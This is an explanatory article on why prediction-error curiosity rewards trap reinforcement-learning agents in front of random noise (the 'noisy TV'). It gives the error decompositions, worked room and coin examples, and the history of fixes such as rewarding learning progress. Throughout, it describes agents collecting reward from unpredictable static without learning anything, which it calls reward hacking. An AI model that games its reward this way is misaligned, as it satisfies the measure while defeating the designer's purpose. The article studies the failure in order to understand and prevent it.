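# Why random noise traps prediction-error curiosity rewards

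## What is a prediction-error curiosity reward, and what is the noisy TV?

A prediction-error curiosity reward is a number that a learning program computes for itself and tries to make large. The program predicts what it will observe next, and the size of its error is its reward. Researchers use such rewards to make programs explore, because the places a program predicts badly are mostly places it does not know yet. The noisy TV is the standard example of this method failing. Random static on a screen stays unpredictable however long the program watches it, so the program can keep earning reward there and stop exploring.

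### Rewards, and learning without them

The setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation (the current screen of a video game, say), chooses an action (move left), and gets back the next observation together with a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and learning means changing the policy so that the expected sum of future rewards goes up. Most methods shrink rewards that lie further off. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so the agent maximises the expected value of

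r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004%.

Extrinsic reward is reward that comes from the task itself, such as points in a game. Ordinary methods do well when this reward arrives every few seconds, but badly when it is sparse. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained agents on a nine-room map from the video game Doom, where the only reward was +1 for finding a vest. The best route from the farthest room took about 350 steps, and an attempt ended after 2,100. Until an agent first reaches the vest, every policy it tries earns zero, and a step towards the vest earns the same as a step into a wall. The agent therefore has to find the vest by wandering randomly before it can start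 to learn.

Often the agent never reaches the reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built another nine-room maze and started the agent in the room furthest from the goal. Agents trained on the goal reward alone did not reach the goal in any trial. The best-known case is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must get past a string of deadly obstacles between one reward and the next. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, it was the only game on which DQN, an early and influential program for learning Atari games from the screen, scored 0% of the human average.

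The usual remedy is to add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself and which does not depend on the task:

r = r_extrinsic + β · r_intrinsic

The coefficient β sets the weight of the bonus. In five Atari games with sparse rewards, Burda and colleagues gave the game score a weight of 1 and the bonus a weight of 0.01, without tuning either, and scores improved in four of the five. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adjusted the weight during training to keep the average bonus below a set limit. Researchers can also drop the extrinsic term and train the agent on the curiosity bonus alone.

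### The prediction-error bonus

A useful bonus should be high in unfamiliar situations and low in familiar ones. In a small world the agent can simply count its visits and pay itself, for example, 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. With camera images or game screens this breaks down, because almost no observation ever occurs twice and nearly every count is one or zero. Prediction error gets round the counting. Alongside its policy, the agent trains a forward model f, which takes the current observation x and the chosen action a and produces a guess at the next observation. Once the real next observation x′ arrives, the bonus is the squared error of the guess:

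r_intrinsic = ‖f(x, a) − x′‖²

The bonus is the sum of the squared differences between the guess and the observation. If the guess is (3, 5) and the observation is (4, 7), the bonus is 1 + 4 = 5. With images, designers usually have a network reduce each screen to a shorter list of features and compute the bonus on those. Burda and colleagues found that bonuses computed on raw pixels worked badly in every environment where they compared them with features, probably because small irrelevant details dominate the error.

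Some forward models produce probabilities instead of a single guess. For these the natural measure of error is surprisal, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened:

r_intrinsic = −log p(x′ | x, a)

With natural logarithms, an outcome the model gave probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, heads on a fair coin has 0.69, and a one-in-a-thousand event has 6.9.

Squared error turns out to be a special case of surprisal. Suppose the model's probabilities form a Gaussian bell curve centred on the guess f(x, a), with the same fixed variance σ² for each of the d numbers that make up the observation. Then

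p(x′ | x, a) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖x′ − f(x, a)‖² / 2σ²)

and minus the logarithm of this is

−log p(x′ | x, a) = ‖x′ − f(x, a)‖² / 2σ² + (d/2) · log(2πσ²)

The last term is the same for every transition, and 1/2σ² is a constant multiplier that β can absorb. Both bonuses therefore rank transitions in the same order, which is why the large-scale study used squared error.

The added constant is harmless if the agent cannot end its own episode early. If it can, for example by dying in a game, a positive constant rewards it for staying alive and a negative one gives it a reason to die early. Achiam and Sastry handled this by shifting the bonuses in such environments so that their average was never negative. They also let the model learn its variances. The squared-error version uses one fixed variance for everything, so the model cannot predict that some things are noisier than others. Learning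 the variance makes the predictions more accurate, but the bonus still contains the noise.

### Why the bonus should fade

These formulas have no term for novelty, but prediction error tends to be higher in unfamiliar situations because the forward model learns from the transitions the agent has been through, and neural networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* with a toy experiment on images of handwritten digits. They trained one network to copy the outputs of another, randomly initialized, frozen network on a mixture of zeros and one other digit. The more examples of the other digit the mixture contained, the smaller the copying error on new images of that digit. Prediction error is therefore a rough substitute for a visit count. Achiam and Sastry write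 that the bonus should ideally vanish once the model matches the world, because by then the agent has explored enough and should learn mainly from the extrinsic reward.

For example, an agent might start in room 1 of a five-room corridor where the only extrinsic reward is +1 in room 5. At first the model predicts nothing well, so everything in room 1 yields a large bonus. After a few thousand steps, the model can predict what the walls look like after a left turn and where the door is, and the bonus in room 1 has fallen to almost nothing. Then the agent happens to go through the door. Room 2 is new, so the prediction error jumps, and the learning algorithm strengthens the actions that came just before the jump. The agent now goes through the door more often, which gives the model more data about room 2, until the bonus there falls too. The peak of the bonus moves down the corridor one room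 at a time, and eventually the agent reaches room 5 and collects the +1. From then on, the extrinsic reward can train the policy.

Real agents behave roughly like this when the environment is predictable enough. In the nine-room maze where training on the goal reward alone had failed, adding the curiosity bonus typically produced agents that reached the goal every time. Burda and colleagues also trained agents on 48 Atari games with no extrinsic reward, and these beat random play in 70% or 75% of the games, depending on the features. In a few games, the curious agent did worse than a random one. In Super Mario Bros., such an agent discovered 11 levels. The agents also learned to avoid dying, although nobody had penalised death. Dying sent them back to the start of the game, which the model already predicted well, so it gave almost no bonus.

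### Two reasons for a wrong prediction

The corridor works because the model can learn to avoid every mistake it makes there, but some mistakes can't be avoided by learning. Suppose a player throws a loaded die without knowing that it lands on six one time in four. After ten throws, the player's estimate of the chance of a six will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. After a thousand throws, it will be off by about 1.4 points, because the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of throws, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains for coin tosses. The player's uncertainty about the bias is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and more data reduces it.

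A player who knows that the chance of a six is exactly 25% still cannot tell whether the next throw will be one. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in what the player observes and cannot be reduced with more data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, likewise treat aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part of the total and epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part. The words come from the Latin *alea*, for dice, and the Greek *episteme*, for knowledge, as Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) note in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*. They add that whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on the model, since somebody who could measure the full physical state of a tossed coin might predict how it lands.

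A prediction error can have both epistemic and aleatoric parts. Burda and colleagues' paper on random network distillation lists four causes of error: the model may have seen too little similar data (the epistemic part), the thing it predicts may be random (the aleatoric part), the model may lack necessary information or be too simple, and training may fail to find the best version of the model. Only a shortage of similar data makes the error a good guide to where to explore, but the bonus includes error from all four causes.

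### A screen of static

Now suppose room 2 of the corridor has a television showing static, with each pixel randomly black or white and a new pattern at every step. The agent enters from room 1 as before. The model learns to predict the room's walls and floor, so they stop contributing to the error. It also learns that black and white are equally likely in the static, so its best guess for every pixel is medium grey. It can't improve on that guess, and every new pattern differs from grey by the same amount, so the bonus in front of the screen is as large on the ten-thousandth step as on the hundredth.

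By then the bonus has faded in room 1 and in the rest of room 2. Rooms 3, 4 and 5 would yield a good bonus for a while, perhaps a larger one than the screen, but the agent has never been there, and its policy learns only from rewards it has received. The screen gives it a steady bonus, so each further step there strengthens the habit of looking at it, and the +1 in room 5 remains uncollected. This is the noisy-TV problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compares such sources of noise to basins of attraction, in which the curious agent gets stuck.

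Other sources of randomness, such as a coin that the agent can flip repeatedly, would trap it just as a television does. OpenAI compares the trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine. Pathak and colleagues use the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model will predict the position of every leaf, so the error stays high, although the leaves are irrelevant to any goal the agent might have. The attraction sometimes helps. One curiosity-driven agent learned to bowl better than agents trained directly on the score, and the OpenAI researchers think this was because the scoreboard flashed in a hard-to-predict way after each strike.

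The thought experiment has two versions. In one, the screen flickers regardless of what the agent does. In the other, the agent has a remote control, and the picture changes at random only when it presses a button. This is called action-triggered noise. Pathak and colleagues proposed predicting only the features of an observation that help identify the agent's own actions, which should exclude moving leaves and static that the agent doesn't control. This filter fails with the remote control because the agent's actions cause the random changes. Burda and colleagues used this version when they put a television in their maze, and they observed that an agent can reward itself without making any progress if it is the source of the randomness.

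The designer wanted the agent to learn about its surroundings and used prediction error to measure how much was left to learn. An agent that keeps watching the static therefore keeps its reward high while learning nothing. This is reward hacking, which means maximising a reward without serving its purpose.

Achiam and Sastry doubted that this matters much in practice. They granted that an agent with a surprisal bonus will seek out the noisiest transitions once its model is fully accurate. But they argued that the bonus is useful long before then, and that an agent that finds the extrinsic reward in time should never reach the noise-seeking stage. This seems right if the television is beyond the goal. It is much less convincing if the television is in room 2, because the agent can start seeking noise once its model has learned the rooms it has already seen, even if it hasn't learned the rest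 of the corridor.

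## Why does the reward for random observations never fade?

The expected prediction error is the sum of an epistemic part, which training reduces, and an aleatoric part, which stays the same whatever the model learns. This holds for both bonuses introduced so far, squared error and surprisal.

### Squared error: noise, bias and variance

Suppose the agent stands in front of the screen of static. Call the next observation X′, and let m be its average over all the frames that could come next. The model makes its guess f before X′ arrives. The guess depends on which frames the agent happened to see during training, so let f̄ be the average guess over all the training histories the agent might have had. The error is then a sum of three pieces:

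f − X′ = (f − f̄) + (f̄ − m) + (m − X′)

Squaring the sum gives the squares of the pieces plus some cross terms. The cross terms average to zero, because f̄ − m is fixed, the other two pieces each average to zero, and the coming frame is independent of the frames that trained the model. With E for the average, this leaves

E‖f − X′‖² = E‖X′ − m‖² + ‖f̄ − m‖² + E‖f − f̄‖²

expected bonus = noise + squared bias + model variance

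The noise is the variance of the observation, which does not depend on the model's guess f. The squared bias measures how far off the guess is on average, and the model variance measures how much the guess varies with chance differences in training. If the model is flexible enough to represent m, more data shrinks the bias and the model variance, but it cannot reduce the noise.

Suppose a screen has 200 pixels, each of which is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability in every frame. A simple model guesses that each pixel's value is the fraction of frames in which it has been white, counting one imaginary black frame at the start. Its guesses begin at black and drift towards 0.5, medium grey. Every pixel is always 0.5 away from its average, so noise contributes 0.25 per pixel to the expected squared error, or 50 for the screen. After n frames, the squared bias is 50/(n+1)² and the model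 variance is 50n/(n+1)². On a poster with 100 white and 100 black pixels that never change, the same model's squared error is 100/(n+1)².

| Frames seen | Noise | Squared bias | Model variance | Bonus for static | Bonus for poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 | 25 |
| 9 | 50 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 55 | 1 |
| 99 | 50 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 50.5 | 0.01 |

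At the start the bonus is 100 for both the poster and the static, so the agent can't use it to tell which of the two it could learn. By the tenth frame the bonus is 1 for the poster and 55 for the static. Noise makes up half of the static's bonus at first, 91% on the tenth frame and 99% on the hundredth. The bonus therefore becomes less informative as the model improves. According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), rewards based on novelty or prediction error generally become increasingly driven by aleatoric uncertainty.

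Some researchers use the distance between guess and observation as the reward, without squaring it. Bhaskara and Wang did this in a grid world where half of the cells showed 200 random black-or-white pixels, drawn anew on every visit. A model that guesses medium grey is off by √(200 × 0.25) ≈ 7.07. A neural network that keeps adjusting to the latest frame will do slightly worse, since its guess keeps shifting around grey.

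A bigger network would not make the reward fade. It could memorise every frame it has seen, but the reward is its error on a frame it has not yet trained on, and the old frames carry no information about the new one.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) argue in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* that an agent should look for the model variance but observes only the total variance. They demonstrated the problem on pairs of handwritten digits. Each 0 was paired with an identical copy, and each 1 with a random digit from 2 to 9. A network trained on squared error to predict the second image from the first could not reduce its error on the random pairs, so they kept producing a much larger bonus than the copies.

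### Surprisal: entropy plus KL divergence

For surprisal, let p(i) be the true probability of outcome i and q(i) the probability that the model gives it. The outcome occurs with probability p(i) and then costs log 1/q(i), so the average surprisal is

Σ p(i) · log 1/q(i) = Σ p(i) · log 1/p(i) + Σ p(i) · log p(i)/q(i)

expected surprisal = entropy + KL divergence

The two sides are equal because log 1/q = log 1/p + log p/q. The entropy depends only on the true probabilities, so the model cannot change it. The KL divergence compares the true probabilities with the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. With logarithms to base 2, the KL divergence is the number of extra bits, above the entropy, needed to store the outcomes with a code designed for the wrong probabilities, as *Competitive Distribution Estimation* (2015) explains.

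Suppose a coin lands on heads 90% of the time, but a model gives heads and tails equal probability. The model's average surprisal is 1 bit per toss, of which 0.47 is the coin's entropy and 0.53 is KL divergence. As the model learns the bias, the KL divergence falls to zero and the entropy remains.

Achiam and Sastry set out to reward the KL divergence alone, a bonus that would fade for static as for everything else. But computing it requires the true probabilities, which the agent does not know, so they left out the entropy and used the surprisal as an approximation. They considered this reasonable as long as the entropy is small and the model is still far from the truth. The approximation gets worse as training moves the model towards the truth, and the entropy of television static is large from the start.

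### A million coin tosses

Suppose the agent repeatedly tosses a fair coin, with a model that does not know in advance whether the coin is fair. The entropy is 1 bit per toss, and learning can reduce only the model's average excess error above that. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025) reviews results on how fast this excess can fall. For an outcome with K possible values, the best estimator has a worst-case average excess of about (K − 1)/(2n) nats after n observations. A coin has K = 2, so the excess is about 1/(2n) nats, or 0.72/n bits.

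After ten tosses of a fair coin, the model has about 0.07 bits per toss left to learn, and after a thousand, about 0.0007. Over n tosses, this learnable part adds up to roughly ½ · log₂ n bits, so each doubling of n adds half a bit. A million tosses therefore produce about a million bits of surprisal, but only about 10 of them come from anything the model could learn, and half of those 10 arrive in the first thousand tosses. An agent with a surprisal bonus collects nearly the same reward for toss 1,000,000 as for toss 1,000.

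A frame of static with 200 random black or white pixels has an entropy of 200 bits, because each of the 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns is equally likely. Even a perfect model, which correctly gives each pattern a probability of about 6 in 10⁶¹, has a surprisal of 200 bits on every frame. Surprisal measures only how predictable a stimulus is, not how useful or relevant it is. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* illustrates this with Itti and Baldi's snow-screen paradox, a thought experiment about television static.

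*Predictability, complexity and learning*, by Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, gives a more general law that includes the coin as a simple case. When a source follows fixed rules, the total information in its data grows in proportion to the time spent watching, unless the source is deterministic. The part that helps to predict the future grows more slowly. If K unknown numbers describe the source, this part grows as (K/2) · log₂ N after N observations, which for the coin (K = 1) is the ½ · log₂ n above. For some sources that no finite list of numbers can describe, it can grow faster, as a power of N, but still more slowly than the total. The fraction of the information that helps prediction therefore tends to zero for every random source of this kind, which the paper calls a law of diminishing returns.

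A bonus based on squared error is related to one based on excess surprisal. When a model fits a curve to data with Gaussian noise, its average squared error divided by the noise variance approaches 1 plus a multiple of the excess surprisal. More data can remove the excess surprisal but not the 1, which comes from the noise.

### Two rooms

A steady bonus is a problem only if it beats the alternatives, so the next question is what an agent does when it can choose. Suppose two rooms lie side by side. One contains static and yields a bonus of 1 per step for ever. The other contains something learnable and yields 10 · 0.9ⁿ after n visits: 10 the first time, then 9, then 8.1 and so on. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two are worth

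static for ever: 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

learnable room for ever: 10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 91.7

The learnable room's bonus starts out ten times larger than the static room's, but the learnable room is still worth less in the long run. The agent can switch rooms, though. Neither bonus grows if the agent waits, so the best plan is always to take the larger one now. After 21 visits the learnable room yields 1.09, which is still more than static, but after 22 visits it yields 0.98, which is less. The agent should therefore spend 22 steps in the learnable room and watch static from then on. This plan is worth about 165, more than either room alone.

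This agent has the correct reward values for both rooms and maximises exactly the sum its designer specified. Raising the learnable room's starting bonus from 10 to 1,000 would only delay the agent's switch to static from after 22 visits to after 66.

Extrinsic reward draws the agent away from static only if it is large enough. Burda and colleagues gave the curiosity bonus a weight of 0.01 in Atari games. With that weight and γ = 0.99, static that yields a bonus of 1 per step is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1. If the agent can instead collect a +1 from the task every 100 steps, with no bonus on the way, the task is worth about 0.58, so the agent does better by watching static. The agent does better on the task only if it can collect the +1 at least every 68 steps or so. This weakens Achiam and Sastry's hope that an agent will be safe if it finds the extrinsic reward before its bonus has shrunk to pure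 entropy, because the outcome also depends on how often the task gives reward and how much weight the designer gives to curiosity.

### When does it pay to leave?

In the example above the learnable room was next door. Now put it k steps away, at the end of a corridor that the model already predicts well and that therefore yields nothing. The agent is watching static that yields h per step. If it leaves, it walks k steps, spends m steps in the learnable room, walks k steps back and watches static again. Leaving pays if

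γᵏ · R > h · (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), where T = 2k + m

R is the discounted sum of the bonuses in the learnable room, counted from arrival. The right-hand side is the bonus the agent would have collected from the static during the T steps it was away. With γ close to 1, this is roughly h · T, so to meet the condition the trip must average more than h per step, including the walk in both directions.

The table shows the longest walk worth taking when h = 1, the room yields 10 · 0.9ⁿ as before, and the agent stays there for the best number of steps.

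| Discount factor | Value of static for ever | Value of learnable room for ever | Longest worthwhile walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 52.6 | 15 steps |
| 0.95 | 20 | 69.0 | 24 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 | 91.7 | 34 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99.1 | 34 steps |

A higher discount factor helps exploration by giving more weight to the distant room's rewards, but it also gives more weight to the endless rewards from the static. Up to 0.99, the agent becomes more willing to travel. Raising the discount factor further changes nothing, because the learnable room's bonuses total only 100 (10 + 9 + 8.1 + …), so no discount factor can make the agent walk 35 steps.

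The size of the static's bonus matters more. At γ = 0.99, doubling it from 1 to 2 cuts the longest worthwhile walk from 34 steps to 12. A bonus of 5 cuts it to one step, and at 10 the agent never leaves the static, because no visit to the learnable room yields more than that.

A larger unexplored region would justify a longer walk, and an agent would never need to return to the noise if it could always find new rooms that gave more reward on average. But if the world contains a finite amount to learn, the agent eventually learns everything close enough to be worth the walk, and then it returns to the noise.

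Experiments on the discount factor have given mixed results. Burda and colleagues varied it in Montezuma's Revenge for agents whose bonus was the error in copying a fixed random network. Agents trained only on the bonus found more rooms with a factor of 0.999 than with 0.99. When the agents also trained on the game score, raising the bonus's discount factor to 0.999 hurt performance. The copying task has no randomness, so these results don't directly test the trade-off with noise, but they suggest that raising a curious agent's discount factor is not a reliable fix.

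### Why agents get stuck earlier

So far the agent has known in advance what every room yields. A real agent learns only from rewards it has received, like the one that never got past the television in the five-room corridor. If the agent in the two-room example finds the static first, it learns that staying there yields a total reward of about 100, but it has no estimate for the learnable room. Spending 22 steps in that room before returning to the static would yield 165, so the agent loses about 65 units of reward by staying put. The bonus is supposed to make the agent explore, but it can't draw the agent to the learnable room until the agent has already explored there.

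The agent in Bhaskara and Wang's grid world is a simple example of the mechanism. It keeps a table with a value for each cell. After each visit it moves the cell's value 5% of the way towards the reward it received, so the value is a running average of past rewards. It then moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest value, except that 30% of the time it picks one of the (usually four) directions at random. It therefore has a 7.5% chance of taking a particular step against its preference. If leaving the noise takes five such steps in a row, each attempt has about a 1 in 420,000 chance of succeeding.

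Agents with neural networks also learn values from the rewards they receive, though they don't store them in a table. They can estimate the value of an unseen room from similar ones. But the way to that room usually leads through places the model has already learned to predict, which have recently yielded almost no reward.

In the grid world, the agent with the raw error bonus spent 11.2% of its early steps in the half with fixed, learnable patterns. By step 15,000 of 35,000, this had fallen to nearly zero. At the end, its model's average error on the learnable patterns was 7.1, the same as guessing medium grey everywhere. A model trained on a randomly moving agent's steps reached 2.3. So the curious agent learned much less than one with no curiosity, and it stopped visiting the learnable half when nearly everything there was still unlearned.

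In this grid, a fixed pattern that the model hasn't learned yields about the same error as static, and each visit to the pattern lowers its error. The learnable cells therefore never had a large initial advantage like the 10 against 1 in the two-room example, so even a perfectly informed agent would have moved to the noise fairly soon. The result confirms that the trap exists, but it can't show how much of it comes from the agent's lack of information.

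### Which noise source does the agent prefer?

Once the model has learned everything within reach, each place yields its noise and nothing else. Burda and colleagues conclude in their large-scale study that the agent will then seek out the transitions with the highest entropy. Distance limits this preference. Suppose the agent is at a source that yields h₁ per step, and a stronger source that yields h₂ lies k steps away. Moving there pays if

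γᵏ · h₂/(1 − γ) > h₁/(1 − γ), which simplifies to γᵏ > h₁/h₂

For a noise source twice as strong, the agent should walk up to 68 steps at γ = 0.99 and up to 692 steps at γ = 0.999. This distance grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The longest worthwhile walk to the learnable room stopped growing at 34 steps because that room's reward would run out, whereas the reward from a noise source never does.

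A surprisal bonus is largest on average for the observations with the highest entropy, provided the model can represent the true probabilities. A squared-error bonus is largest for those with the highest variance, which may be different observations. Suppose a coin toss turns all 200 pixels of a screen either black or white. The outcome has 1 bit of entropy, while a frame of static has 200 bits, so an accurate model's surprisal is 200 times larger for the static. But a model trained on squared error predicts medium grey in both cases and is off by 0.5 on every pixel, so both yield a bonus of 50 (200 × 0.5²). The fixed bell curve behind squared error can't represent "all black or all white", so the KL divergence for the coin never reaches zero.

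More generally, if a transition leads to screen A with probability p and otherwise to screen B, its noise term is

p(1 − p) · ‖A − B‖²

A single random event is therefore enough to attract the agent if its two outcomes look different enough. Burda and colleagues found such a case in Montezuma's Revenge, where the game was set to sometimes repeat the previous action at random. An agent rewarded for its forward model's errors ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, a repeated action determined which room appeared on the next screen, and the model could not predict which it would be.

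## How early was the problem recognised?

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Munich, warned that an agent rewarded for its prediction errors would concentrate on randomness. He had first proposed such a reward about a year earlier, and now suggested rewarding improvement in the predictions instead. The name "noisy TV" came much later and was in use by 2018, when several research groups had gone back to rewarding the raw error.

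### Curiosity and boredom

Schmidhuber published the original idea in a technical report in 1990 and again in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). His design used two recurrent neural networks, which can remember earlier inputs. One, the world model, predicted the next inputs from everything the agent had seen and done so far, and the other, the controller, chose the actions. An extra output of the world model learned to predict how large the model's own error would be, and the controller looked for actions that made this output large. The design needed no separate mechanism for exploration because, as Schmidhuber (2010) notes in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, the mechanism that learned to reach ordinary goals also produced the curiosity.

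The "boredom" in the title is the fading of the bonus, which moves the agent in the five-room corridor on from each room. But the bonus fades only if the model improves. Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, wrote that his early papers had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that the model would improve wherever its error was high.

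### The warning

Schmidhuber corrected the assumption in his 1991 paper for a neural networks conference in Singapore. He wrote that in non-deterministic environments the controller "will focus on parts of the environmental dynamics which are inherently unpredictable". He explained that the reward continues even though the model cannot be expected to improve, which is the effect the noise term describes.

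Schmidhuber treated noise together with a second problem. Some parts of an environment follow fixed rules that are very hard to learn, and an agent that seeks large errors may spend its time on these while easier things remain unlearned. He wanted a system that would learn the easy things first. He argued that in both cases the agent has to learn how much it would gain from further learning. The size of the error doesn't show this, because the error stays high both for noise and for rules too hard for the model to learn.

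According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), which cites Schmidhuber's 1991 work, the problem "quickly emerged" when the original reward was used in random environments. In his Singapore paper of that year, Schmidhuber argued that the problem existed but reported no run in which an agent got stuck. Burda and colleagues ran that experiment in 2018, with a television in a maze.

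### A reward for improvement

The system in the Singapore paper consists of four neural networks:

- M, the world model, predicts the next observation.
- C, the confidence module, receives the same input as M and predicts how far off M will be.
- Q estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state.
- A, the controller, learns to choose the action that Q rates highest.

At each step the agent usually takes A's action and sometimes a random one. M makes its prediction, the agent observes what happens, and M and C both train on the result. Then C estimates M's error a second time, for the same input. The curiosity reward is the difference between the two estimates:

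r_intrinsic = expected error before the update − expected error after the update

Q learns from the sum of this reward and any extrinsic reward. Because it takes later rewards into account, the agent can learn to pass through states where its model improves little to reach states where it will improve more. This was the first form of learning progress, which rewards a decrease in error. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes it as moving curiosity from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand".

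A reward of this kind has a limited total, because the differences add up to the first estimate minus the last. Suppose that C's estimates are exactly right for the 200-pixel static and the 200-pixel poster in the earlier table of squared errors. The static's error starts at 100 and falls towards 50, so the agent can never collect more than 50 from it. With the raw error as reward, it would collect at least 50 on every frame. The poster's error falls from 100 to 0, which yields 100 in total. The first frame yields 25 for the static and 75 for the poster. From the fourth frame on, the static yields slightly more, because the model is still learning that its average is grey, but by then both rewards are small and shrinking.

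C's estimates are inexact in practice. An unusual frame pushes the estimate up and the next one pushes it down, so the agent receives small punishments and rewards in turn. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues, who built curious robots in the 2000s, criticised the design for this. They wrote that a comparison between just before and just after one experience can be sensitive to random fluctuations, and that it works only if the model learns slowly. Schmidhuber quotes the objection in his 2010 review and replies that the small changes cancel each other. They do on average, but the agent has to average over many visits to benefit, so the objection holds for an agent that learns its values from a few recent rewards.

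The Singapore paper also contains a second design, which replaces C with a network H. H learns to predict how the next training step will change M's output, and the reward is the size of the predicted change. When the agent watches static, training pushes M's output back and forth, so H's best prediction is no change and the reward is close to zero. This works because H averages the changes before the agent takes their size. If the agent took the size of each individual change, static would always produce some reward.

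### What the test showed

Schmidhuber tested the four networks in a two-dimensional world with 100 states, which reacted to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules. He counted M's squared error on the fixed reactions only, so failing to predict the noise did not count against M. This error fell up to 10 times faster with the curiosity reward than with random search. He attributed this to the curious agent soon concentrating on the states where M could still improve, while random search wasted time on the others.

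The Singapore paper omits most of what a reader would need to judge this. It doesn't report a curve, the number of steps or repetitions, or the number of random states, and "up to" describes the best case. Schmidhuber refers to a technical report from April 1991 for details. He also left networks with hidden units for later experiments, which suggests that the networks in this one were little more than lookup tables.

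The choice of random search as the baseline matters more. Random search wastes time both on noise and on what the model already knows, and any reasonable curiosity reward would avoid the latter. Schmidhuber did not run an agent with the 1990 reward in the same world, so the result supports directed exploration but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding noise.

### The competence map

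Sebastian Thrun and Knut Moller developed a similar idea at the same time, first in a report from March 1991 and then in *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*. They trained a second network, the competence map, to predict the squared error of a robot's world model, and made the robot seek actions with high predicted error. They shared the optimistic assumption of 1990 that the robot would learn the most from these actions. They do not discuss noise. They cite Schmidhuber's April 1991 report, but as an example of preferring states with high prediction error.

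The simulated room was predictable, so nothing went wrong. The robot had to reach a goal without hitting the walls or an obstacle, and two equally good routes led round the obstacle. With the competence map, it found both routes and crashed 4,000 times in 15,000 runs. A robot that only pursued the goal found one route and crashed 11,000 times. One that moved at random found neither and crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs. The robot with the competence map also learned the best model, with 0.4% of the initial error left, compared with 0.7% and 2.5% for the other two.

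The competence map has a feature that would have weakened the pull of noise. Because a network gradually forgets what it no longer practises, Thrun and Moller picked five random combinations of state and action at every step and trained the map a little towards the largest possible error for them. The predicted error therefore rises slowly wherever the robot has not been for a while. A moderately noisy place would hold the robot only until some neglected place had a higher predicted error. Thrun and Moller could also cap the errors that the robot's own experience feeds into the map. With a low cap, the robot prefers rarely visited places however noisy the others are. They used the highest possible cap, which gives the least protection.

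### Why a random state can be worth a visit

In 1995 Schmidhuber returned to randomness with two colleagues and a cleaner measure of learning. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, gave the agent the task of learning the probability of every transition in a small world. The agent counts how often it has tried an action in a state, and how often each next state followed. The observed frequencies p̂ are its estimates of the probabilities, and its reward is the amount by which one more trial changes them:

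r_intrinsic = Σₖ |p̂ₖ after the trial − p̂ₖ before the trial|

If the agent has made c trials and the next one leads to state k, this works out as

r_intrinsic = 2(1 − p̂ₖ)/(c + 1)

If an action always has the same result, p̂ₖ is 1 after the first trial and the reward is zero from then on. If the results are random, the reward shrinks in proportion to 1/c. The thousandth toss of a fair coin gives a reward of about 0.001 on average, and a million tosses give only about 13 in total, roughly half of it in the first thousand. A surprisal bonus would have given about a million bits over the same tosses. Storck and colleagues also tried the change in entropy and the KL divergence between the new and old estimates, and both shrink in the same way.

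This reward favours visiting random states, because the agent can learn a deterministic action from a single trial but needs many trials to learn a set of probabilities. Storck and colleagues wanted this bias, and wrote that the agent should explore high-entropy distributions more than low-entropy ones. A curious agent should watch a loaded die until it knows the odds and then leave, even though it still can't predict the next throw. It should likewise watch static only until it has learned the probabilities.

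The experiments used worlds with the states in a row. In every state except the last, one action moves the agent to the next state and the others leave it where it is. In the last state, every action leads to a state chosen at random, so only the transitions from that state take more than one trial to learn. The table gives the results for a world with 10 states and 10 actions. Each figure is the KL divergence between the true and estimated transition probabilities, summed over all 100 combinations of state and action, so lower is better.

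| Trials | Random search | Reward: change in entropy | Reward: change in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.97 | 67.73 | 65.49 |
| 4,096 | 2.74 | 10.57 | 5.30 |
| 8,192 | 3.72 | 4.08 | 3.88 |
| 16,384 | 4.11 | 2.44 | 2.30 |
| 262,144 | 1.07 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

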